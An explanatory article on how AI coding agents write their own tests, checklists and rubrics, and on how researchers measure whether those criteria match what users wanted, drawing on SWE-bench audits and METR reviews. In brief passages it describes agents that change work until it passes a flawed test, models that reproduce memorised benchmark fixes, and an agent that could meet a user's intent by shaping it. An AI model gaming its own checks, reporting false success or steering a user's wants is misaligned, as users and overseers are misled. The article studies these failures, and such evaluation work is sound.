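# How AI agents write their own success criteria, tests and rubrics

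## What does it mean for an agent to write its own definition of done?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reading the results, until it decides to stop or something outside it ends the run. People give agents many open-ended tasks without specifying what a finished result would look like, so the agent has to decide. It may write tests for its own code, draft a checklist or grade its own output, and it uses these checks to decide when to stop and whether to report success.

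The phrase "definition of done" comes from software teams. *What is a Definition of Done?*, a page from the training organisation Scrum.org, explains that in Scrum, a method for organising such teams, the phrase means the characteristics and standards that a new piece of a product must meet before release, and that the developers commit to it. A self-set criterion is a condition for success written by the agent rather than the person who set the task.

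The word "agent" long had no agreed meaning. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter before settling on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.) A tool is anything the model can ask other software to do for it, such as opening a file or running a program. The harness is the software that carries out those requests, feeds the results back and runs the loop. Willison takes "to achieve a goal" to mean that the loop has a stopping condition. He left out who sets the goal, because one model can hand a task to another. OpenAI's definition, which Willison found too vague, does include a user, on whose behalf the agent works.

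An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, uses the word for those whose instructions the model should give weight to. An agent can have several principals at once. OpenAI, for example, describes a chain of command with instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users. In the simplest case, one user makes one request.

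Even then, the request leaves out some of what the user wants. Anthropic separates the immediate desire (fix this bug) from the final goal (a program that works) and from background standards the user might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. An agent can read a request too literally or too freely. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new arguments in it. Anthropic wants its models to look for the most plausible reading, to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. But questions take up the user's time, and an agent that works through the night may have nobody to ask, so it fills in many of the missing requirements itself.

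### The loop

Anthropic's developer documentation describes the loop this way: the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats until the task is complete. Somebody has to decide what "complete" means, and the cycle has five steps when that decision is included.

1. Read the request, along with whatever else bears on it, such as project files or earlier messages.
2. Settle on criteria. The agent may write them down, or it may leave them unwritten, and then they surface only when it judges the result.
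3. Do the work.
4. Check the work by running the tests, going down the list or rereading the result.
5. Revise and check again, or stop and report.

Real runs are less orderly than these steps. In the talk *Building Agents With the Claude Agent SDK*, Anthropic employee Shihipar (2025) advises developers to check work throughout the loop, not only at the end. The harness can also end a run early, for instance at a spending limit, before anyone has judged the work finished. In step 5, an agent whose work fails its own test can change either the work or the test.

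*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) presents a loop of this kind as an algorithm. Its inputs are a request $x$, a model $M$, and three prompts $p$ that ask for a draft, feedback and a revision. The symbol $\|$ joins texts end to end.

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

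$y_0$ is the first draft, $fb_t$ is the feedback on draft number $t$, and $y_{t+1}$ is the next draft, which the model writes with all earlier drafts and feedback in view. After each round of feedback, the program checks a stop condition, $\text{stop}(fb_t, t)$. It halts the loop after a fixed number of rounds, or when the feedback contains a signal that the draft needs no more work. The same model $M$ appears in every line, so the model under review also supplies the evidence for stopping.

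In the experiments, the researchers wrote the feedback prompts, with worked examples for each kind of task, so the model did not have to invent its criteria from scratch. They also capped the loop at four rounds. On writing dialogue, GPT-4's head-to-head preference score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, though GPT-4 was also the judge. On school maths problems, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues trace the difference to step 4, because ChatGPT's feedback on maths was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The model rarely noticed its mistakes, but it could repair some of them when an outside source identified the wrong answers, which raised the gain above 5%.

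### One request in three forms

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that splits a restaurant bill fairly. The agent writes this, in the programming language Python:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    return [round(total / people, 2)] * people
```

The function divides the total by the number of people, rounds to the cent and gives everyone that amount. To check it, the agent can write a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and checks what it does:

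```python
assert split_bill(100.00, 3) == [33.33, 33.33, 33.33]
```

This line is an assertion, which states the expected result and fails if the actual result differs. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2022) defines a test case as an input paired with an expected output. Inputs are easy to make up, but the expected output needs a source, called the test oracle. Here the oracle is the agent's own calculation that a third of 100.00 is 33.33.

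The test passes, but the shares add up to 99.99, and the user, who has to pay the restaurant, wanted the total to equal the bill.

The agent could have drafted a rubric instead, which is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. A rubric made up of yes-or-no items is a checklist:

- Does everyone pay the same amount?
- Does the function round each share to the cent?
- Does it work for two people as well as for ten?

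All three answers are yes. The agent could instead have skipped the list and acted as an LLM judge, a language model that grades work or chooses between two pieces of it. Its verdict might read: "Pass. The function divides the total equally and everyone pays the same share, which is fair." The judge can also be a different agent from the one that did the work. Anthropic's developer guide *Loop engineering* recommends a second agent for code review, arguing that a reviewer with fresh context is less biased.

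A computer can run a test and get the same answer every time. Rubrics and judges can cover qualities that no assertion can express, such as whether a letter strikes the right tone. In this example the choice of form makes no difference, because the agent had already made its mistake at step 2, when it took "fairly" to mean "equally" without thinking further.

Programmers know this problem well. Money for PHP's *Why a Money library for PHP?* quotes a 2002 book by Martin Fowler and others on how easily rounding loses pennies. Money for PHP, a code library, hands out the leftover cents until none remain. Betterment's *A Functional Approach to Penny-Precise Allocation* describes a version of this method that guarantees an exact total by working in whole cents, dividing, and distributing the remainder. For the restaurant bill, dividing 10,000 cents among three people gives 3,333 each with one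 left over, so the shares are 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33.

Arithmetic alone does not always settle which result is right. Shopify, the e-commerce company, gives the example of two fees, 2.4% and 2.9%, on a $10.10 sale. Rounding each fee before adding them gives $0.53, while adding them before rounding gives $0.54. Shopify advises developers to start by telling the people responsible for the project where the rounding happens. Another diner might have been happy for everyone to pay $33.34 and leave the extra two cents on the table, and an agent that sees only the word "fairly" cannot know which result its user wants.

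### Missed and invented requirements

The agent's test contains two mistakes. It does not check that the shares add up to the bill. This is a missed requirement, meaning something the principal wanted that the self-set criteria do not check. The test also requires everyone to pay the same amount, to the cent, which is an invented requirement because the user never needed it. When 100.00 is split among three people, no function can make the shares equal and also make them add up to the bill.

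These two terms describe criteria, and two more describe the results of applying them to a particular piece of work. A false pass is work that meets the agent's own criteria but not the principal's intent, and a false failure is work that meets the intent but not the criteria. In the table, the "equal shares" test is the assertion above, and the "sum" test, which the agent should have written, checks that the shares add up to 100.00.

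| | Work meets the principal's intent | Work does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-set criteria: pass** | Correct pass. Shares of 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33 pass the sum test. | False pass. Three shares of 33.33 pass the equal-shares test. |
| **Self-set criteria: fail** | False failure. Shares of 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33 fail the equal-shares test. | Correct failure. Three shares of 33.33 fail the sum test. |

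A missed requirement doesn't always lead to a false pass, since the agent may handle the odd cent out of habit even if no test calls for it. The test input also matters, because the good function and the bad one both split 90.00 among three people as 30.00 each. An invented requirement can be harmless too. If the agent decides that a bill-splitter must have an option for tips, the user simply gets that option. In a loop, though, a false failure seldom lasts. An agent whose correct function fails the equal-shares test may "fix" it until every share is 33.33, which turns the false failure into a false pass.

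If the user had come back to complain that the shares add up to 99.99, the agent's next test would have been a reproduction test, which is meant to fail while a reported bug is present and pass once it is fixed. Such a complaint gives the agent part of the user's intent in the user's own words, which it lacked at the start.

### Where the practice comes from

Programmers tested their own code long before language models did. Agile Alliance's timeline of the subject lists a 1976 book in which Glenford Myers said that developers should never do so. Kent Beck wrote a testing framework called SUnit in 1994 and demonstrated test-driven development, in which the test comes before the code, at a conference in October 1995. His book on the method followed in 2002. Beck's later essay, *Canon TDD*, describes the procedure as listing the scenarios to cover, turning one into a runnable test, changing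 the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, and repeating until the list is empty. This stopping rule is limited by which scenarios the programmer thinks of. *What is TDD*, from the online course TDD MOOC, quotes a programmer who reasons, "can I think of any other tests? No. I must be done." The practice was extended to language models in 2022 with CodeT, in which Chen and colleagues at Microsoft had one model write both the code and the tests because they thought it unrealistic to expect users to supply tests for every problem. Self-Refine followed in 2023, with feedback in prose. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that writes up to six unit tests for itself and keeps revising its code until it passes them.

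CodeT used its tests to choose among finished solutions. The model wrote, say, 100 solutions to a problem and a large number of tests, and a program ran every solution on every test. The program then grouped the solutions that passed exactly the same tests and scored each group by multiplying the number of solutions by the number of tests they passed. Agreement between solutions can therefore outweigh passing more tests, as in one illustration where two solutions that pass three tests (score 6) beat a lone solution that passes four (score 4). On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the share that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved with a single submission rose from 47.0% to 65.8%. Researchers still compare other methods with CodeT, for example in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026). CodeT assumes that the model produces solutions and tests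 independently of each other and that wrong solutions seldom agree. These assumptions could fail for the bill-splitter, because a model that takes "fairly" to mean "equally" may well do so in both its solutions and its tests.

In Reflexion the tests decide when to stop, so their errors matter more. Shinn and colleagues measured those errors against hidden tests, which the agent never sees and which determine whether its work succeeded. (When the tasks are reported issues in existing software, the share an agent resolves by this standard is called the resolution rate.) Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They attribute most of this difference to the rate of false passes. Of the solutions that passed all of the agent's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP.

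Of the solutions that failed the agent's tests, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were correct. Shinn and colleagues still prefer these false failures to false passes. After a false failure, the agent gets another turn and may notice that the test was wrong and keep the code, while a false pass ends the loop and the agent submits the wrong answer.

"Correct" in these figures means only that a solution passed the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 7.77 tests per problem in HumanEval and 3.1 in the version of MBPP that they used. Three tests are a weak check on whether code does what somebody wanted, even when the task is a function of a few lines.

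## How can anyone tell whether an agent's criteria match what was wanted?

Researchers can't check an agent's criteria directly against what its principal had in mind, so they compare the criteria with a stand-in that sorts finished work into good and bad without relying on the agent. They use hidden tests, rubrics written by people, the verdict of whoever would have to accept the work, and people's preferences between finished outputs. Any of the four can be wrong about what the principal wanted.

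Once a study has a stand-in, measuring the match comes down to counting. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, did this for sets of yes-or-no checks on a language model's outputs, with people's grades as the stand-in. They define coverage, $c$, as the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the false failure rate, $f$, as the share of good outputs that the checks fail. A single alignment score combines the two:

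$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2\,c\,(1-f)}{c + (1-f)}$$

The researchers tested this on 100 product descriptions, 49 of which two of them had graded as bad. When a language model chose the criteria unaided, it produced nine checks that caught 49% of the bad descriptions. When the researchers chose the criteria, four checks caught 73%. The false failure rate was 39% both times, so the higher coverage raised the alignment score from 54% to 66%. The comparison favours the researchers, since the same team picked the criteria and graded the outputs. On a second task, extracting information from transcripts of medical calls, the checks caught 33% of the bad outputs either way.

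Any error in the stand-in carries over into figures like these. Take all the work that passes an agent's own criteria, and suppose that a share $e$ of it is truly wrong. If the stand-in rejects a share $r$ of the good work and accepts a share $a$ of the bad work, the study will report a false pass rate of

$$\hat{e} = e(1-a) + (1-e)\,r$$

Suppose $e$ is 10%. If the stand-in rejects all the bad work and a tenth of the good work, the reported rate is 19%. If it accepts all the good work and half of the bad, the reported rate is 5%, even though the agent's criteria are equally good in both cases.

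### Hidden tests

For coding agents, the usual stand-in for what was wanted is a set of hidden tests. For much of 2024 and 2025, these usually came from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or change request) that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a change to the code. The patch must then pass every test in two sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the developers' fix, and check that the patch has not broken anything else.

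The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had many tests that could reject a correct fix. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as the "Verified" set.

The filtering missed many flawed problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% the tests were too narrow and enforced details of one solution. In 18.8% the tests were too wide and checked for things that the problem description left out. Another 5.1% had various other flaws.

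One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. A wide case comes from sympy, a mathematics library. The developers' change fixed three issues. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Both cases involve invented requirements, which here come from the benchmark.

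The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. That is a minimum, because the audit left out the other 362 problems, but it is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated earlier. Auditing problems that models fail is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because lenient tests let wrong solutions pass.

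OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, meaning that models' training data had included the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some real fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a release of the software from around that time had introduced it.

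A resolution rate on SWE-bench Verified combines skill at fixing bugs with luck in guessing names and memory of the answers, and nobody can separate them from the score alone. In a study of agents' own tests, narrow hidden tests make those tests look worse than they are. If a correct patch passes the agent's tests but fails a hidden test because `get_annotation` is missing, that counts as a false pass. Memory makes the agent's tests look better, because an agent that remembers the real fix can write a test that agrees with the hidden one without working anything out from the request. Comparisons between two ways of running the same model on the same problems are more reliable, because the flawed problems count against both. Even so, a gap of a few points could come from one method keeping the model closer to the project's naming habits.

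OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too.

### The verdict of those who must accept the work

Maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official code. They consider much that tests leave out, such as readability and documentation. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has twice compared maintainers' standards with tests.

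The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions. It passed all of those tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but one of these lacked part of the core functionality, three had inadequate documentation and all four had inadequate tests of their own. METR estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, while the human developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task.

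Four patches is a very small sample, METR's staff reviewed them instead of the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. The second comparison, by METR (2026), addressed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues, without being told who or what had written each one. For each patch, they decided whether to merge it or request changes.

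The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only about 68% of them, though their projects had merged all of them years before. METR treats that figure as the ceiling and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 points below the pass rate on the hidden tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

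Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or passed the tests without fixing the issue. Even when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, scores were about half of what the tests gave. The models had a single attempt with no feedback, which human contributors seldom face, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

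In a side result, METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but I would not use it to dismiss the audit. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a problem's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether these particular patches deserved merging. A patch can fail an unfair test and also have faults of its own. In addition, METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and OpenAI deliberately looked at hard problems. METR's main result does not depend much on the one-in-27 figure, because correcting for wrongly rejected patches gave similar scores.

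Acceptance is also an imperfect stand-in for what was wanted. The 68% means that maintainers re-reviewing old work without their usual automated checks disagreed with their own projects' decisions almost a third of the time. A maintainer's verdict also may not represent the intent of the person the agent is working for. That person could be the maintainer, who has to live with the code for years, or someone who reported a bug, who wants it fixed and may not care how the code reads.

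### Rubrics and preferences

A meal plan or a lesson has no tests to run and often no maintainer, but researchers can ask people to write a rubric and use it as the reference. RubricBench, covered in a later section, takes this approach. The rubric's content then depends on who writes it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) collected criteria for tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching from experts, lay people who had sought help from such experts, and five language models. The experts, thinking of long-term benefit, wrote criteria about facts and preventing misconceptions. The lay users cared more about presentation and whether they could use the answer. The models mostly wrote procedural checks tied to the immediate instructions. If an agent's checklist for a meal plan leaves out a point that only the dietitians raised, the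 omission counts as a missed requirement under an expert rubric but not under a lay one.

A good rubric can also be misapplied by the judge, which is often an LLM. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. It reversed the meaning of the criterion and kept the conversation and answer the same, so a judge that reads the criterion should reverse its verdict. The judge did so for 16.8% of answers written by the language model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by another, LLaMA. A perfect judge might not have reached 100%, because a third model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria and an answer can sometimes meet neither a criterion nor its opposite. But these limitations hardly explain a figure as low as 16.8%. A judge like this seems to grade on a general impression of the answer, regardless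 of the rubric.

One way to avoid writing criteria is to show a person two finished outputs and ask which is better. People can often answer this even when they could not have described what they wanted, which makes the method attractive for essays and designs. But a preference only ranks the outputs, so if both leave the restaurant a cent short of the bill, one of them is still chosen. A preference also comes without reasons, so it cannot identify the requirement that an agent's checklist missed.

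People judging finished work can also be swayed by surface impressions. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who scored language models' answers over three rounds tended to reward density and the number of references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They merged the several criteria they were given into a few overall impressions, and they explained their scores differently even when the scores agreed. These evaluators scored answers rather than choosing between pairs, but I see no reason why people choosing between two answers would be less impressed by a longer list of references.

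### When people change their criteria

Each stand-in discussed so far is a faulty copy of what the principal wanted. A harder problem arises if the principal wants something different after seeing the work. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen.

The participants all had experience building products on language models. The researchers gave them a task in which GPT-3.5 Turbo picks out up to three well-known entities (people, companies and so on) from each of 100 tweets and describes each entity in a sentence. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks for its outputs, thinking aloud as they worked. They could ask EvalGen to suggest criteria using GPT-4, write their own, or grade some outputs first. EvalGen then generated several versions of each check and kept the one that best matched the participant's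 thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered what those criteria were by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, began by failing any output that contained an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another had to rethink the rule against hashtags after finding that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant admitted to giving bad grades to outputs that did not seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

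Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to how the model behaved. They also ask whether the "ground truth" such studies try to match exists at all.

The observation is convincing, but the study is weak evidence for the larger doubt. The researchers supplied the tweet task, and most participants kept it unchanged. People with no stake in a task start with little intent, so some of the drift may be people learning somebody else's assignment. Seven of the nine also had GPT-4 suggest criteria before they graded anything, so some of the criteria they later revised were never theirs. The proper-noun case looks to me like lowered expectations, since those two participants may have wanted proper nouns throughout and settled for what GPT-3.5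 could do.

Later work by Szymanski and colleagues supports part of the finding. They collected criteria from experts, lay users and models twice, first when they had seen only the prompt and again after they had seen an output. The criteria changed, and they converged because all three groups began to write about features of the output. The people also reacted to errors and gaps in the output, while the models did not. If an agent waits until it has a draft before writing its checklist, the checklist may therefore only describe the draft. But the experts often produced their criteria from the prompt alone.

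Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared both times without warning. Its two ratings agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. A researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before one could be confident that their opinion had changed. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by only 0.44 points, which could be due to chance, and the weight that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. Much of the apparent drift may therefore be random variation in ratings by researchers whose priorities stayed fairly steady.

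The same study shows how a noisy stand-in can mislead. Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues tuned a language model to the first set of ratings and used it to select new ideas. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, which would normally count as a success, but the gain disappeared once the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea.

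### Was there a fixed intent to match?

One could conclude from all this that the user had no prior intent for the agent's criteria to match. *Agentic Web* (2025), a survey of research on agents, cites psychological research showing that people often construct preferences at the moment of decision, influenced by the options in front of them. If intent forms only when the output appears, criteria the agent wrote beforehand cannot be wrong about it.

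Users can have some criteria before they see any output and form others only afterwards. The user of the bill-splitter wanted the shares to add up to the bill before any code existed, and would have said so if asked, even if they only noticed the missing cent in the output. But the same user might not have known who should pay the odd cent until they saw a list of shares.

*AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work together with users, similarly separates preferences that users hold but have not stated from those they realise only once the agent shows them relevant information. It notes that direct questions cannot bring out the second kind. It also allows for preferences the user is willing to compromise on, a category that may describe the proper nouns better than drift does.

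Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, turn the idea into a formal model. Let $I_t$ be the set of requirements that a user has formed by turn $t$ of a conversation. Then

$$I_0 \subseteq I_1 \subseteq \dots \subseteq I_T$$

The simulated user starts with a few broad requirements, such as a poem with an animal in it, and ends with specific ones, such as a haiku with a tabby cat. The user adds a requirement when the assistant asks about it specifically or produces a draft that satisfies it. An open question like "what type of pet?" adds no requirement, because the user does not know yet. In a trial with 75 real people, models trained on these simulated users led to higher satisfaction and faster completion.

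This model assumes that $I_0$ is never discarded, so part of the user's intent is fixed from the start. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users sometimes abandon an intent or go back on it, and the two people who relaxed their proper-noun rule did something the formula rules out. Kim and colleagues also point out that their model describes users discovering what they were already disposed to want. If a user instead forms a want entirely from what the assistant shows them, the assistant has far more influence over the result, and an agent could then meet the user's intent by shaping it.

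Some hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified pass both before and after the fix, and these protect behaviour that people relied on before any patch existed. Others check for details such as the name `get_annotation`, which became a requirement only because one developer's solution happened to use it. It is reasonable to blame an agent for breaking the existing behaviour, but not for failing to guess the name.

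A study can ask principals for their criteria before and after they see the work, as Szymanski and colleagues did, and keep the two lists separate. The first list, plus anything the principal would have agreed to immediately if asked, is the fair standard for judging what the agent missed. Requirements the agent invented are better judged after the principal has seen the work, since only then can they tell whether they like an extra they never asked for.

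## What tests do coding agents write, and do those tests help them solve more tasks?

When a coding agent is given a bug report, the success criteria it sets for itself are usually small programs that it writes as it works. Suppose the bill-splitter is part of a larger project, and a user reports that three people sharing a bill of 100.00 end up a cent short. The agent typically starts by searching for the code responsible. It then writes a reproduction test, perhaps a few lines that call `split_bill(100.00, 3)` and add up the shares, and runs it to confirm that the total is 99.99. It edits the function, runs the test again and gets 100.00. It may also try edge cases, which are unusual inputs such as a bill of zero or a single diner. Finally, it runs the project's existing tests to check whether the edit broke anything else.

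Coding agents differ in whether they write a test to reproduce the bug, and in when they write their tests. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, traced the steps five agents took on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Agentless, AutoCodeRover and MASAI follow a fixed sequence of steps that includes reproducing the bug, so they wrote a reproduction test for practically every issue. SWE-Agent and OpenHands, which let the language model choose each action, skipped reproduction more often. They also tended to write tests only after they had a patch, while MASAI wrote its tests early.

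The last step is hard because a large project can have thousands of tests and the agent has to pick the relevant ones. Ceka and colleagues counted a choice as relevant if it included a file that the benchmark uses to check for breakage. AutoCodeRover always met this standard because it runs every test. Agentless met it in 45% of cases and MASAI in 4%.

### How often does a reproduction test reproduce the bug?

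Ceka and colleagues found that reproduction tests written by Agentless and SWE-Agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, triggered the reported bug only 41% to 57% of the time. They identified some of these cases by searching the logs for "Issue reproduced", which Agentless has its scripts print when they detect the faulty behaviour. A script that mistook another error for the reported bug could therefore still count.

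A patch counts as a false pass if it passes the agent's reproduction test but fails the benchmark's hidden tests, the usual stand-in for correctness. This happened on 17% to 26% of the issues for which SWE-Agent produced a patch, and on 4% to 5% for Agentless. Ceka and colleagues attribute Agentless's lower rate to its fixed workflow, but part of the gap may exist because Agentless's patches passed its own tests less often and so had fewer chances to pass wrongly. The denominators include patches that never passed the agent's test, so the share of wrong patches among those that did pass must be higher. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with Reflexion's 16.3% on MBPP, which is a share of passing solutions only.

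To see whether more attempts would help, Ceka and colleagues had Agentless write up to 40 reproduction tests for each of 50 issues, now using Claude Sonnet 4. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The least random setting worked best, with 46% of tests reproducing the bug. Higher temperatures mostly produced more varied errors. For 11 of the 50 issues, no test worked at any temperature, which they attribute to vague bug reports.

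Telling the model which files, functions and lines probably contained the bug raised the number of successful tests from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. On one issue in the sympy library, the number rose from 1 in 30 to 30 in 30. But an agent can search the code for the bug's location itself. If the bug report never explains what the user saw go wrong, the agent can't learn that from the code, and further attempts repeat the same guess.

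### What six models did when testing was optional

The agents in that study ran on models from 2024, and some had a built-in testing step. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026, a different team from CodeT's) examined newer models that were left to decide whether to write tests, which ones and when. It analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, all with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness whose only tool is a command line. The harness's standard prompt has one sentence about testing: "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust."

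Of the 5,000 runs, 3,000 came from public records of six models each attempting all 500 issues under the standard prompt. The researchers searched each record for new test files.

| Model | Issues resolved | Issues with a new test file | Test files per such issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 3.6 |
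| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.7 |

How often models write test files doesn't explain why some do better than others on this benchmark. GPT-5.2 wrote a test file for only 12 of the 500 issues and scored within three points of the top model. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one for nearly every issue but resolved fewer issues than GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 may have checked its work much more often than the 2.4% suggests. Chen and colleagues counted only Python files that the agent wrote out in full and whose names follow the usual conventions for tests, such as `test_split.py`. That excludes a script called `reproduce.py`, a few lines of code typed straight into the command line, and runs of the project's existing tests.

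Within a single model, the link between tests and success is a little stronger. The published counts imply that DeepSeek resolved 63% of the issues for which it wrote a test file and 40% of the others. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures are 76% and 68%. Kimi wrote tests for all but 12 issues, which leaves little to compare. DeepSeek's gap may not be a benefit of testing, because a run that gets stuck early may never write a test and will usually fail for the same reason it got stuck. Chen and colleagues do not treat these comparisons as causal.

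Across the models, agents wrote their first test file about 40% of the way through a run and their last about 80% of the way through. Gemini 3 Pro wrote its tests in a short stretch just after the middle, while MiniMax M2 spread them over more than half of the run. On issues that the agents failed to resolve, the period of test writing covered 43% of the run on average, compared with 38% on resolved issues, and the agents ran their test files more often (6.45 times per issue, compared with 4.82). Heavy testing is partly a result of hard issues, because agents keep testing when they are struggling.

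#### Printed values and assertions

Most of what these files contain is not testing in the strict sense. Two lines about the bill-splitter show the difference:

```python
print(split_bill(100.00, 3))
assert split_bill(100.00, 3) == [33.34, 33.33, 33.33]
```

A `print` statement displays a value that the agent has to read and judge, whereas an assertion fails automatically if the result is wrong. Across the five models that wrote enough test files to compare, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, or about five prints for every assertion. Every model wrote more prints than assertions. Between 70.1% and 77.9% of the prints showed a concrete result, such as what a function returned, and most of the rest reported errors or whether an operation had succeeded.

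A programmer hunting a bug does much the same, and printing is a sensible way to find out what unfamiliar code does. But it means the agent often has no written criterion. The model judges the output as it reads it, without recording its standard, so nobody can later compare that standard with what the user wanted. The agent also forms its standard after seeing the result, so the criteria may merely describe the draft, a problem that Szymanski and colleagues' work also raised.

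Most of the assertions the agents wrote checked for one exact value, from 51.5% for Gemini 3 Pro to 59.7% for DeepSeek. Another 17% to 23% checked some property of the result, such as whether a list contains a certain item, and 15% to 20% checked only basics, such as whether a result exists or has the right type. Only 3.5% to 9.2% allowed a range of values or a small deviation, or checked for a particular error.

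In these runs the agent often has to supply that exact value itself, so it may invent a requirement, as when the bill-splitter's test required three equal shares. However, the test the agent should have written, that the shares add up to 100.00, is also an exact check. The category is based only on an assertion's form, so we can't use it to tell how many assertions check for something the user never needed.

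### Asking for tests, and forbidding them

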